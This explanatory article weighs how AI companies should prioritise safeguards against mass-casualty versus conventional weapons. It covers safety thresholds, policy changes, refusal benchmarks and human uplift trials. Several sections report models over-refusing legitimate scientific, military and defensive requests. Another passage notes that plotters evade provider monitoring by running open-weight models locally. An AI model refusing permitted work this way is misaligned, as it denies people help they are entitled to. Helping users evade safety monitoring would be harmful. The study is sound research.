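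Plotters can avoid the provider by running an open-weight model on their own computer. One user of the Islamic State's server recommended this because companies such as OpenAI "may report you to the feds". Models that run on an ordinary computer are often much weaker than the leading commercial ones, but Broekaert and Clarke doubt this will deter terrorists, since many tasks do not need the best model. The police would have to detect such a plotter in other ways, such as through a suspicious purchase of restricted precursors or a test that the neighbours hear.

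## The view that weapons of mass destruction should come first

Measuring how much an AI model could help an attacker takes many people. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of how much one Amazon model would help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. An outside firm ran the study with nearly 800 participants. Companies are unlikely to run a study that large for every weapon a user might ask about.

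People who hold this view want the most thorough tests and the strongest safeguards for weapons that could kill thousands in one successful attack. They can agree that AI helps bomb-makers, and accept everything Klempner says about bombs, and still think that AI companies should deal with pandemics first.

### Thresholds for some weapons, rules for the rest

Companies apply this view through safety frameworks, in which they list the dangerous abilities they will test for and say what they will do if a model has them. A capability threshold in these frameworks is the level of ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards.

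Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for weapons, which cover only chemical and biological ones. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. It reaches the higher threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist to develop a new weapon. Anthropic means expertise that perhaps a few hundred people have, and weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19.

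In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety document, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

At the lower threshold, Anthropic promises classifiers, separate AI systems that check conversations and block dangerous ones. It also promises exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways past the safeguards, and security against theft of the model. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that Anthropic will keep these protections whatever its competitors do.

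Anthropic's framework for catastrophic risks has no threshold for nuclear weapons, explosives or missiles. Anthropic mentions weapons development in a threshold about AI that automates research, but for now it tests only for the automation of AI research itself. It describes catastrophic risks as harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves other harms mainly to its rules for users.

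Amazon's framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. A model crosses the CBRN threshold if it can give a non-expert expert-level guidance, beyond what public sources offer, that enables them to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. Amazon must then add safeguards or pause the model's deployment, as Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*. They justify the choice of domains by citing severe risks to public safety.

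| | Anthropic's safety framework | Anthropic's rules for users | Amazon's safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Banned | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Banned | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Banned without the system owner's permission | Threshold |
| Explosives | No threshold | Banned | No threshold |
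| Missiles | No threshold | Banned as weapons delivery systems | No threshold |

The ban on using Claude to help design bombs is a rule of use, which places duties on the customer. If a customer asks for such help, Anthropic can issue a warning or close the account. But the ban does not require Anthropic, as a threshold would, to find out how good Claude is at designing bombs or to hold back a model that is too good at it.

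Amazon's study shows why the duty to test matters. The outside firm judged the model below the CBRN threshold overall, but found that it improved the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon then strengthened its filters and monitoring for that subject. Neither company's framework calls for a similar study of explosives.

### Anthropic's changing rules on explosives

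Anthropic at first banned using Claude to make weapons, explosives or other systems designed to harm people, without singling out any type. In August 2025 it announced a more specific ban on developing high-yield explosives or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The Verge compared the two versions in *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape* and noted that Anthropic had not highlighted the change in its own summary.

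The text that applied until November 2026, archived in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, also kept a general ban on explosives, which covered even a small home-made bomb. But Anthropic had put only high-yield explosives in the same clause as nuclear and biological weapons, which fits the idea that weapons should be ranked by severity.

The weapons section of Anthropic's current *Usage Policy*, in effect since 12 November 2026, no longer uses the term "high-yield". A single clause now covers CBRN weapons, explosive devices of any size, including improvised ones, and precursors to those devices. Anthropic also bans developing weapons delivery systems and software for aiming or firing weapons.

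Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications and says the company drew on misuse it had seen, including in weapons development. The change makes little difference to a would-be bomber, because Anthropic already banned bombs, but it means Anthropic's rules for users no longer rank explosives by size. Anthropic still ranks weapons by severity when deciding which abilities need a threshold.

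### Probability times severity

The usual way to compare a rare disaster with frequent smaller attacks is by expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. In an invented example, a deliberate pandemic that would kill a million people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, so its expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year. A hundred bombings a year that killed ten people each would cause the same number of deaths.

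The two dangers are equal on average, but over ten years the bombings would kill about 10,000 people, while there would be a 99% chance of no pandemic. A company would therefore spend everything on bombs if it went by its record of past attacks, or everything on pandemics if it planned for the worst case.

The value of an AI safeguard depends on how much AI adds to a danger and how much of that addition the safeguard can prevent, so it can differ between the two dangers even when their totals are equal. The figures below are also invented.

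| | Expected deaths a year without AI | Increase from AI | Extra deaths | Share that safeguards prevent | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 50% | 250 |
| Bombings, if AI helps little | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Bombings, if AI helps a lot | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 50% | 250 |
| Pandemic, if 100 times less likely | 10 | 50% | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |

The first two rows support putting mass-casualty weapons first. AI may add little to published bomb-making instructions, and an attacker can use those if a chatbot refuses to help. The expertise to develop a new biological weapon is much scarcer, so AI could add more and a refusal could prevent more. If AI helps bombers as much as Brobst fears, refusing to help with biological weapons loses this advantage. If the pandemic is a hundred times less likely than in the first row, safeguards against bombings save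 more lives than safeguards against the pandemic, even though they are less effective.

Nobody can rule out an error of that size, given how widely the estimates for nuclear terrorism that Downes and Hobbs collected vary.

Whether small or large attacks cause more deaths overall depends on how quickly attacks become rarer as they become deadlier. Suppose that 100 attacks a year kill ten people each. If attacks that kill ten times as many people are only five times as rare, those that kill 10,000 would cause an average of 8,000 deaths a year, compared with 1,000 from the smallest. If attacks instead become twenty times as rare with each tenfold increase in deaths, those that kill 10,000 would cause an average of only 125 deaths a year. Larger attacks cause more deaths overall whenever each tenfold increase in deaths per attack makes attacks less than ten times as rare.

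Records of terrorism are a reasonable guide to the frequency of small attacks, but they contain almost nothing about attacks that kill 10,000 people or more. AI may also make some large attacks easier, which would make past records less reliable as a guide. The calculation therefore clarifies what the two sides disagree about but cannot settle the disagreement.

### The case for preparing for the likeliest attacks

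In his article for Breaking Defense, Brobst compares the AI companies to someone so worried about an asteroid that they stare at the sky and fall into an open manhole. He points out that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have hired CBRN specialists, discuss CBRN threats repeatedly in their risk reports and give grants to organisations that work to reduce them. He sees much less such work on conventional weapons, although he thinks terrorists are most likely to use AI for those.

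Past attacks support him on likelihood. No terrorist has carried out a nuclear or radiological attack, and the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001 killed five people. Single bombings have often killed more people than the deadliest chemical attack by terrorists. Companies rank CBRN weapons by their worst possible effects but tend to judge bombs by their usual effects. A fair comparison would use the whole range of outcomes for both, including failed chemical attacks and unusually deadly bombings.

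Brobst wants companies to take conventional threats about as seriously as CBRN weapons, without neglecting the latter. He wants them to hire experts on terrorism and conventional arms, and to consider the probability of each threat as well as its magnitude. He also wants them to work with police and intelligence agencies to identify suspicious accounts, even when the conversations do not immediately break the company's rules.

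His most important recommendation is stronger safeguards on conventional weapons, especially when users ask for translations of technical manuals or designs for replacement parts. These would be hard to apply well, because soldiers, museum curators and demining teams also need weapons manuals translated. The plan to look for suspicious accounts would expose some innocent people to investigation.

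Brobst also argues from the companies' own interest. AI is already unpopular with the American public, and a major attack that involved it could lead to hasty regulation, compulsory surveillance of users or limits on the distribution of models. An attack could have these effects even if it killed far fewer people than a pandemic would. Even a company that ranked pandemics first on moral grounds might therefore have a commercial reason to prepare for bombs, because it is more likely to face the consequences of a bombing than of a pandemic.

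Tech Against Terrorism makes the related complaint that governments' security reviews of new models concentrate on cyber and CBRN risks and treat terrorism as secondary. The group wants developers to make terrorist misuse a separate safety category and test for it before release, rather than relying on general safety work to catch it.

The group's results do not fit neatly with the idea that developers protect only against mass-casualty weapons. The 27 models in its first test refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, buying firearms or improvised chemical weapons. The models guarded fairly well against explosives requests without a threshold, but not against requests about crude chemical weapons, even though these belong to a CBRN category. The group advises developers to extend refusal training beyond the most recognisable threats,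 which suggests that a request's resemblance to a well-known danger may matter more than its formal category. Refusal rates do not measure how useful the remaining answers were.

### Why severity might still come first

Defenders of the companies' priorities can accept that bombings are more likely. Their best answer is that if someone uses a chatbot to plan a bombing, the company can study the conversation and improve its safeguards before the next attempt. A pandemic might kill millions before anyone found out what had gone wrong, so safeguards against one have to work the first time.

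Anthropic's experience with conventional weapons fits this description. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists conventional weapons development among seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic has since introduced new classifiers to block such work and rewritten its rules. However, a company can learn this way only from conversations it can see, which excludes those with open-weight models run at home. Learning from attacks also means accepting that some early ones will succeed, which is harder to defend when the danger is already known.

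Defenders can also argue that a threshold for explosives would be hard to write. Amazon's CBRN threshold requires material help beyond public sources. If Amazon applied the same test to simple bombs, a model might never cross the threshold, because the public sources are already so good. A looser test, such as whether the model can explain how explosives work, would include any model trained on a chemistry textbook. Researchers could avoid this problem by measuring how much a model helps with a harmless but comparable task, but someone would still have to decide how much help was too much.

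Stricter safeguards would also cause more over-refusals. Anthropic lets some cybersecurity and life-science professionals apply for adjusted safeguards, but its policy names no such programme for explosives. If it applied equally strict filters to explosives, blasting engineers at quarries would need a similar arrangement. The risk of over-refusals is a reason to set up a programme before tightening the filters, but it is no reason to avoid testing.

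A large company, at least, can test for conventional weapons without doing less work on pandemics. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes new tests in which models wrote and improved flight software for simulated attack drones. Across all the conditions, the best model hit its target in 20% of launches, and a leading Chinese open-weight model did so in 1.6%. No model was reliable in the hardest conditions. Anthropic accepts that simulations cannot replace tests with real hardware, and that materials and manufacturing equipment remain important constraints.

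These tests partly answer Brobst's complaint, but they leave out the attackers he and Hadley worry about most. Writing drone software is closer to a military engineer's work than to a lone bomber's, and so is the misuse that prompted the new safeguards. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Anthropic documented three cases of conventional weapons work in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen, where the details point to the Houthi movement. Anthropic now has dedicated tests for armed drones, but it has not published an equivalent test of how much its models would help a novice build a bomb.

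## The view that technical knowledge should stay open

Nearly everyone who asks about explosives or rockets means no harm, so a strict safeguard mostly turns away harmless people. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million people ask a chatbot about explosives in a year and 100 of them are planning an attack. If the chatbot wrongly refuses 5% of the others, it turns away about 50,000 harmless people. It may refuse all 100 attackers, but some of them will find the answer in a library.

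Most of these refusals only send someone to a handbook for a few minutes. If each of the 50,000 people lost ten minutes, the total would be about 8,300 hours, or between four and five years of one person's work. Most people would accept that to prevent a single death. The case for openness therefore rests on refusals that do more harm than wasting time, and on what happens to a subject once people can no longer discuss it freely.

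### Knowledge that prevents accidents

Safety knowledge that would protect a bomber also protects people who need it for legitimate reasons. A safety officer needs to know which chemicals a warehouse must keep apart. An amateur rocketeer needs to know why motors burst, so that spectators can stand far enough away. Deminers need to understand the devices they clear, and a chemistry student who can't find out why an experiment is dangerous may try it anyway.

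Secrecy can also hide mistakes from the people who would correct them. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *From classified to commonplace*, gives an example from the American debate about whether to build the hydrogen bomb. Scientists could make moral and political arguments in public, but not technical ones. The public never heard one strong objection, that the new weapon would slow the production of atomic bombs while the country still had few. In 1950, officials ordered everyone in the nuclear establishment to keep quiet about "technical information". It was hard to say where technical information ended, so the order discouraged discussion of the whole subject.

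### The Progressive case

In 1979, the US government went to court to stop The Progressive, a left-wing monthly, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer who opposed nuclear weapons, had pieced the article together from unclassified sources and conversations with scientists. He believed that secrecy led citizens to leave nuclear policy to experts. The magazine had sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, and the department replied that a significant part of it was secret.

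The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons as "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it is created. It argued that even public facts could cause serious harm when combined. The Progressive accepted that press freedom has limits, but denied that the article would do the "immediate, direct, and irreparable harm" that could justify blocking its publication. Its editor, Erwin Knoll, said that the country's security depended on open debate.

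In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren sided with the government and compared the two mistakes the court could make. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that, whereas wrongly allowing the article might contribute to a nuclear war. Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes a large industry.

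The secrecy then spread beyond the article. According to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator to point out published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. When the magazine asked Warren to lift the order, the reply was classified, and the defendants could not read it. Another newspaper then published a letter from a member of the public that also disclosed the secret, and the government gave up. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the case, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), on 1 October, and Morland's article came out in November.

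The case decided very little. Warren's preliminary injunction was a temporary order made before a full trial, and the appeals court never ruled on it. No higher court settled whether the government may classify what a citizen works out from public sources. Wellerstein notes that the government dropped the case without giving up the "born secret" rule. MTSU considers Warren's opinion a continuing precedent, but a district judge's ruling does not bind other courts. Warren's ruling also rested on a law about nuclear weapons, so it settled nothing about conventional explosives or rockets.

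The aftermath gives the advocates of openness some support. Wellerstein writes that no other country, except possibly Israel, developed a hydrogen bomb during the rest of the Cold War. In his view, the article showed that information was not the main obstacle, because a country also needed materials, experience and a large nuclear industry. But the promised benefits were also small. Reporters showed little interest in the secret once they had heard it, and a former arms control official argued that the article had increased neither public scrutiny nor pressure for disarmament. Like the Nth Country Experiment, this history is less reassuring about home-made bombs.

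### How often models refuse legitimate questions

Researchers can now partly measure how much restriction hinders legitimate work by asking AI models legitimate questions and counting the refusals. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 141 requests for help with protein design, in 47 sets of three. Each set asks for the same kind of work on three proteins: an ordinary human one, one from a microbe that needs careful handling, and one that is a toxin or comes from a tightly controlled organism. The researchers put every request to 19 models five times and had other AI models classify the answers. They also wrote 15 openly harmful requests that any careful model should refuse.

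| Model | Refused, human protein | Refused, highest-risk protein | Refused, openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.4% | 6.8% | 89.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

Kimi refused nearly everything, so a high refusal rate does not show that a model can identify dangerous requests. Stricter safeguards can also increase mistaken refusals without stopping any more dangerous requests. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the human-protein requests and its successor refused 76.6%, but the older model had already refused every request in the highest-risk group.

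If these rates applied to the million people asking about explosives, Grok would refuse about 30,000 harmless users and Opus 4.7 about 766,000, and both would refuse the attackers who stated their purpose. Much over-refusal therefore looks avoidable. But attackers may hide their purpose, and Grok did not refuse 18% of the highest-risk requests. Whether it should have refused them is debatable, because those requests described legitimate research. The rates also depend on the general instructions a model receives. When Weidener and colleagues varied these instructions in a smaller test, the refusal rates of the models from companies other than Anthropic changed by 27 to 87 percentage points.

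Military questions are closer to the subject of explosives. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models on 221 realistic questions that US Army veterans wrote. Refusal rates ranged from 25.8% for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. These rates overstate the problem in ordinary military work because the veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse as unsafe. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and benefits if general ones look unsuitable.

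*ARMOR 2025* (2026), another military benchmark, found that outright refusals were rare. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused nine questions, or 1.7%, and Claude 4.5 Haiku refused six. The refusals tended to concern serious matters, such as when soldiers may use force and how they should treat detainees. The two benchmarks differ so much that a refusal rate means little unless the reader knows how the researchers chose the questions.

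*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using 2,390 real requests from a competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague answers as refusals. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 6.6% for the open-weight Llama 3.3. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit", compared with 11.2% of the rest. They refused most often, 43.8% of the time, when asked for help strengthening a system against attack. A deminer might have similar trouble, since it is hard to ask how to make a bomb safe without mentioning explosives.

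In an older test, *Forbidden Science* (Noever and McKee, 2025) put 512 scientific questions, mostly about controlled drugs, to four models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% and a Mistral model refused none. Some questions asked how to make a drug stronger, so many of Claude's refusals may have been right.

None of these tests covered quarry blasting, demining or rocketry, and results from one field may not apply to another. For example, Amazon's Nova Pro refused none of the human-protein requests but 91.3% of the veterans' questions. Developers could create tests for these fields that penalise models both for refusing safe questions and for answering dangerous ones. Krishna and colleagues describe such a test for chemistry, in which a model sees images of 105 chemicals and has to answer the safe questions and refuse the dangerous ones. They report only a single combined score, which does not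 show how many safe questions the model refused.

### The case for open-weight models

Open-weight models are the most direct way to keep technical help available, because no company can withdraw them once they are released. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, which developed Llama, argued in a 2024 letter that open models let organisations train their own versions, protect their data and avoid depending on one supplier. He also expected open models to be safer, because many people could examine them. A year later, he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it released openly.

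Scientists have practical reasons to want such models. Many now use AI to automate a series of research steps, and a refusal at any step stops the whole series. Weidener and colleagues cite a protein design experiment in which three of six leading models refused every task. A new version of a company's model may also refuse work that the previous version did, as happened with Claude Opus, whereas a downloaded model stays the same. Cost is another reason. Noever and McKee ran a small Mistral model on their own equipment for a part of their study that needed many repeated questions.

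Open weights do not have to mean weak safeguards, though critics can point to the last row of the table, where Llama refused only one of 75 attempts to get openly harmful help and Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 did no better. NVIDIA's Nemotron, also an open-weight model, refused most of the harmful requests and almost none of the human-protein ones. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b refused 97% of the veterans' questions. The lasting difference from closed models is that a developer cannot correct an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, or stop users from making versions without the safeguards. This matters little if the model adds little to what a textbook offers, but it matters more as models get better at teaching.

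### Publishing and tutoring

The main objection to the case for openness is that a chatbot can coach users as well as give them information. A chemistry teacher who would lend any pupil a textbook might still refuse to coach one who seemed to be building a bomb. Amazon's threshold for CBRN weapons reflects this distinction, since it concerns "expert-level, interactive instruction" rather than the facts a model contains. Export controls exempt much published research, but the reasons for that exemption do not automatically apply to a chatbot that answers follow-up questions and adapts to the user.

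Long before chatbots, Warren made the related point that even if Morland's facts were public, it had taken skill to ask the right questions and pick out the relevant facts. Readers of the article would not need that skill, and Warren feared the article would give them "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". As an example, he recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked a seemingly elementary point, and that no other physicist noticed for about a year. Morland's article provided this help on one subject, but a model can provide it to millions of people on any subject they choose.

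Defenders of openness can answer that students value being able to ask follow-up questions as much as attackers do, so the benefits grow along with the risk. They can also doubt that models teach better than the sources. Noever and McKee found that a public database run by the US National Institutes of Health gave detailed answers to questions that some models refused, and they thought models tended to leave out important details. But they tested models from 2024 or earlier, and today's models are much better.

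A company could explain a subject freely and restrict only help that comes close to making something. Anthropic seems to do this in biology, where its models refused 10.1% of requests to predict the structure of a harmless protein and 83.6% of requests to design a harmless enzyme. This approach protects general education but hinders engineers, whose job is to make things.

### Verified access for professionals

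Verified access is a compromise in which a company relaxes its safeguards for people who prove who they are and what they do. Anthropic already offers this to some cybersecurity and life-science professionals. For explosives, a company could check a blasting licence or confirm with an employer that the user works there. It could then answer detailed questions and keep records in case the user turned out to be dangerous.

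The check has to happen outside the conversation, because anyone can claim to be an engineer. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised, compared with 11.6% of other requests. Part of the gap may reflect harder questions, but some of it remained when the researchers removed the claims and asked again. They suggest that models have learned to treat such claims as a trick. Suspicion of unproven claims is reasonable, but it means honest users do worse by explaining themselves.

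A scheme based on licences and employers would exclude many people with good reasons to ask. Students have not qualified yet, and hobbyists have no employer in the field. Novelists, independent researchers and journalists like Morland may have no credentials. A local demining group in a poor country might find it harder than a large contractor would to satisfy an American company, even if the group's need was more urgent. Other organisations could vouch for some of these people. Universities know their students, and American rocketry associations already certify members who want to fly larger motors.

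Verifying users also reveals little about their intent. An engineer in a foreign missile programme may have excellent credentials, and a licensed blaster can become an extremist. These people can make better use of detailed advice than a novice. A company would therefore still have to monitor verified accounts, which some legitimate users would dislike.

Students and writers would lose little if a company checked users' credentials only before helping them build or repair a particular device. If it checked them before discussing explosives at all, students and writers could no longer use its AI to learn about the subject, though licensed professionals still could.

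## Whether AI helps novices more than a search engine does

The most direct way to test whether AI helps novices is to give it to a randomly chosen half of a group and compare their results with the other half's. Researchers have run such trials on biology, hacking and the planning of CBRN attacks. On some written tasks, novices with AI did several times as well as those without it. But in the largest trial in a real laboratory, novices with AI completed the hardest work no more often than those without it. No such public trial seems to exist for explosives, so any answer there has to be inferred from these other fields.

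### How an uplift study works

Researchers can test this by randomly assigning novices to two groups. The control group gets the internet without AI, and the other group gets the same internet plus one or more AI models. Everyone attempts the same task with the same time limit, and graders score the results without knowing who had AI. Without random assignment, the chatbot users might do better because they were younger or more persistent. Random assignment spreads such differences between the groups, more evenly when the groups are larger.

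Keeping a control group from using AI takes some effort now that search engines put AI-written summaries above their results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) blocked every AI tool they knew of, both on participants' devices and on the network, but four of the 76 people in their control group admitted to using one occasionally.

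A control group like this no longer resembles the public, because anyone who uses a search engine today gets some AI help without asking. The comparison therefore measures what AI as a whole has added, rather than the risk added by one more model. Anthropic says in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, that it similarly measures uplift against the tools available in 2023.

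Researchers can test novices with written or physical tasks. Written tasks are cheap and safe, and they can cover a whole plot, but experts have to guess whether a written plan would work. Physical tasks have results that researchers can observe, such as whether cells in a dish are alive or dead. However, they take longer and cost more, and researchers have to substitute a harmless procedure for anything dangerous.

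### Absolute and relative uplift

Researchers can report the same result in two ways. In a hypothetical study, 1,000 novices attempt each of two repairs with a search engine, and another 1,000 attempt each repair with both a search engine and a chatbot.

| Repair | Succeed with a search engine | Succeed with a chatbot too | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dripping tap | 500 | 600 | 10 percentage points | 1.2 times |
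| Mechanical watch | 10 | 40 | 3 percentage points | 4 times |

The chatbot makes success four times as likely on the watch, a much larger relative uplift than on the tap. But it leads to 100 more working taps and only 30 more working watches. Relative uplift tends to be largest on tasks that almost nobody can do without the chatbot, and it can't exceed a factor of two on a task that half the control group completes.

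For a plot with several independent stages, the relative increase in a stage's chance of success matters more than the increase in percentage points. Raising one stage from 5% to 17% more than triples the overall chance of success, while raising it from 50% to 62% increases the overall chance by about a quarter.

### Written questions with known answers

The strongest evidence that AI helps novices comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, mostly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of difficult biology tasks. Participants worked entirely on computers and had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with AI could use several leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

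AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times the accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) of 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), and the 4.16 appears to be one too, since 17% is only about three and a half times 5%. The effect is still large, and even the bottom of the interval is well above 1, which would mean no effect.

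On a test of practical virology, the novices' average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7% with AI. Experts scored 22.2% without AI, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, which suggests that the novices sometimes rejected good answers or asked for the wrong thing.

AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. The organisers gave everybody the key published paper, and Zhang and colleagues think this made the task a test of reading rather than of finding information. The result is weak evidence because the organisers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. It fits the sceptics' view that a chatbot adds little for someone who already has a good text.

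The study has other weaknesses. Ten participants, who had no scientific background, alternated between working with and without AI instead of being randomly assigned to one or the other. Some participants had experience in testing language models, so they may have been better at using them than an ordinary novice. The novices also judged their own answers poorly, although AI helped somewhat. When they said they were 100% confident, those with AI were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for those without it.

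### Plans that experts have to judge

Attack plans can't be graded against a list of correct answers, so evaluators have to judge them. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tried to make this judging less arbitrary by setting the rules in advance in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They work for Amazon and Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, and tested a model that Amazon had not yet released.

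Gupta and colleagues' novices had a little relevant education. For chemical weapons, for example, they had to have passed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but could not have a degree in it. The researchers reasoned that someone with no science education could not act on the advice, while a trained chemist might not need it.

One group wrote a plan with a search engine, and another wrote one with the model's help. A third group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. This design separates help in creating a plan from help in improving one. Experts who did not know which plans had involved AI scored each plan's stages for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. An uplift counted as material only if it was statistically significant (too large to be plausibly due to chance), equaled at least a tenth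 of the scoring scale, and appeared in both the new plans and the revised ones.

The study had 527 participants. Only the plans for radiological weapons met this standard, and biological plans showed the least sign of uplift. Krishna and colleagues reported a similar pattern for Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite, but the two papers may describe the same experiment, so counting them as separate evidence would be unwise.

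In chemistry, experts judged the model's instruction to be at least as good as an expert's in 69% of cases, but the technical quality of the plans did not improve. A company that tested only the quality of a model's answers would have expected much more uplift than the study found. However, nobody carried out the plans, so the experts may have missed improvements that would matter in practice, or rewarded plans that only read well.

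### What developers' own trials found

The table below draws mainly on Gupta and colleagues' comparison of their study with ten earlier ones, nearly all about biology. It adds Meta's trial from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview.

| Trial | Participants | Written task | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Plan a biological attack | No significant difference |
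| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | Biological threat tasks | Mild gain at most, not significant after correction |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Mixed CBRN tasks | No significant difference |
| Meta, 2024 | Teams of two | Plan a chemical or biological attack | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 per group | Plan to acquire a biological weapon | Scores 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4, 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4 |
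| Anthropic, 2026 | 6 to 12 biologists per group | Write a protocol for producing a virus | Fewer critical errors, but no complete protocol |

The later trials found more uplift, as one would expect if better models help more, but the groups are so small that one or two people can change the result. In the 2026 trial, Anthropic counted how many of 18 possible errors each participant made, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 on average, and those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6. An earlier group with Claude Opus 4.5, an even older model, averaged 5.6. That group had four days instead of three, which may explain why it made fewer errors than the Opus 4.6 group.

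The participants had doctoral-level training, so the trial provides little evidence about novices. It suggests that the person using the model is becoming less important in written work. The five protocols the model wrote by itself averaged 4.0 errors, slightly fewer than those the biologists wrote with its help.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people without a scientific education each had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used the company's new open-weight model, Beam, and ten used a rival model, Kimi K3. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. But 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one Kimi user earned 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the Kimi group would have averaged 1.1. Because nobody worked with a search engine alone, the trial can't show whether either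 model helped novices more than a search engine would have.

Few developers have run such trials. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with running one, although OpenAI and Meta had tested older models. Anthropic already treats several of its models as having reached its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, its assessments therefore focus on whether a model can replace or speed up experts. This is a reasonable use of a limited budget, but the company will produce less new evidence about novices as a result.

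### Novices in a real laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest of novices doing physical work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions each. Using a harmless virus, they attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The group with AI could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous biology switched off.

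The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%). That difference narrowly missed significance among all participants but reached it among those who attended nearly every session. The AI group also took about six fewer days on average to grow cells.

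AI helped people make progress on the tasks more than it helped them finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group got that far. They also combined data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI may have made success slightly less likely. They chose this combined analysis after seeing that few people had finished, which makes it less convincing than the measure they had chosen beforehand.

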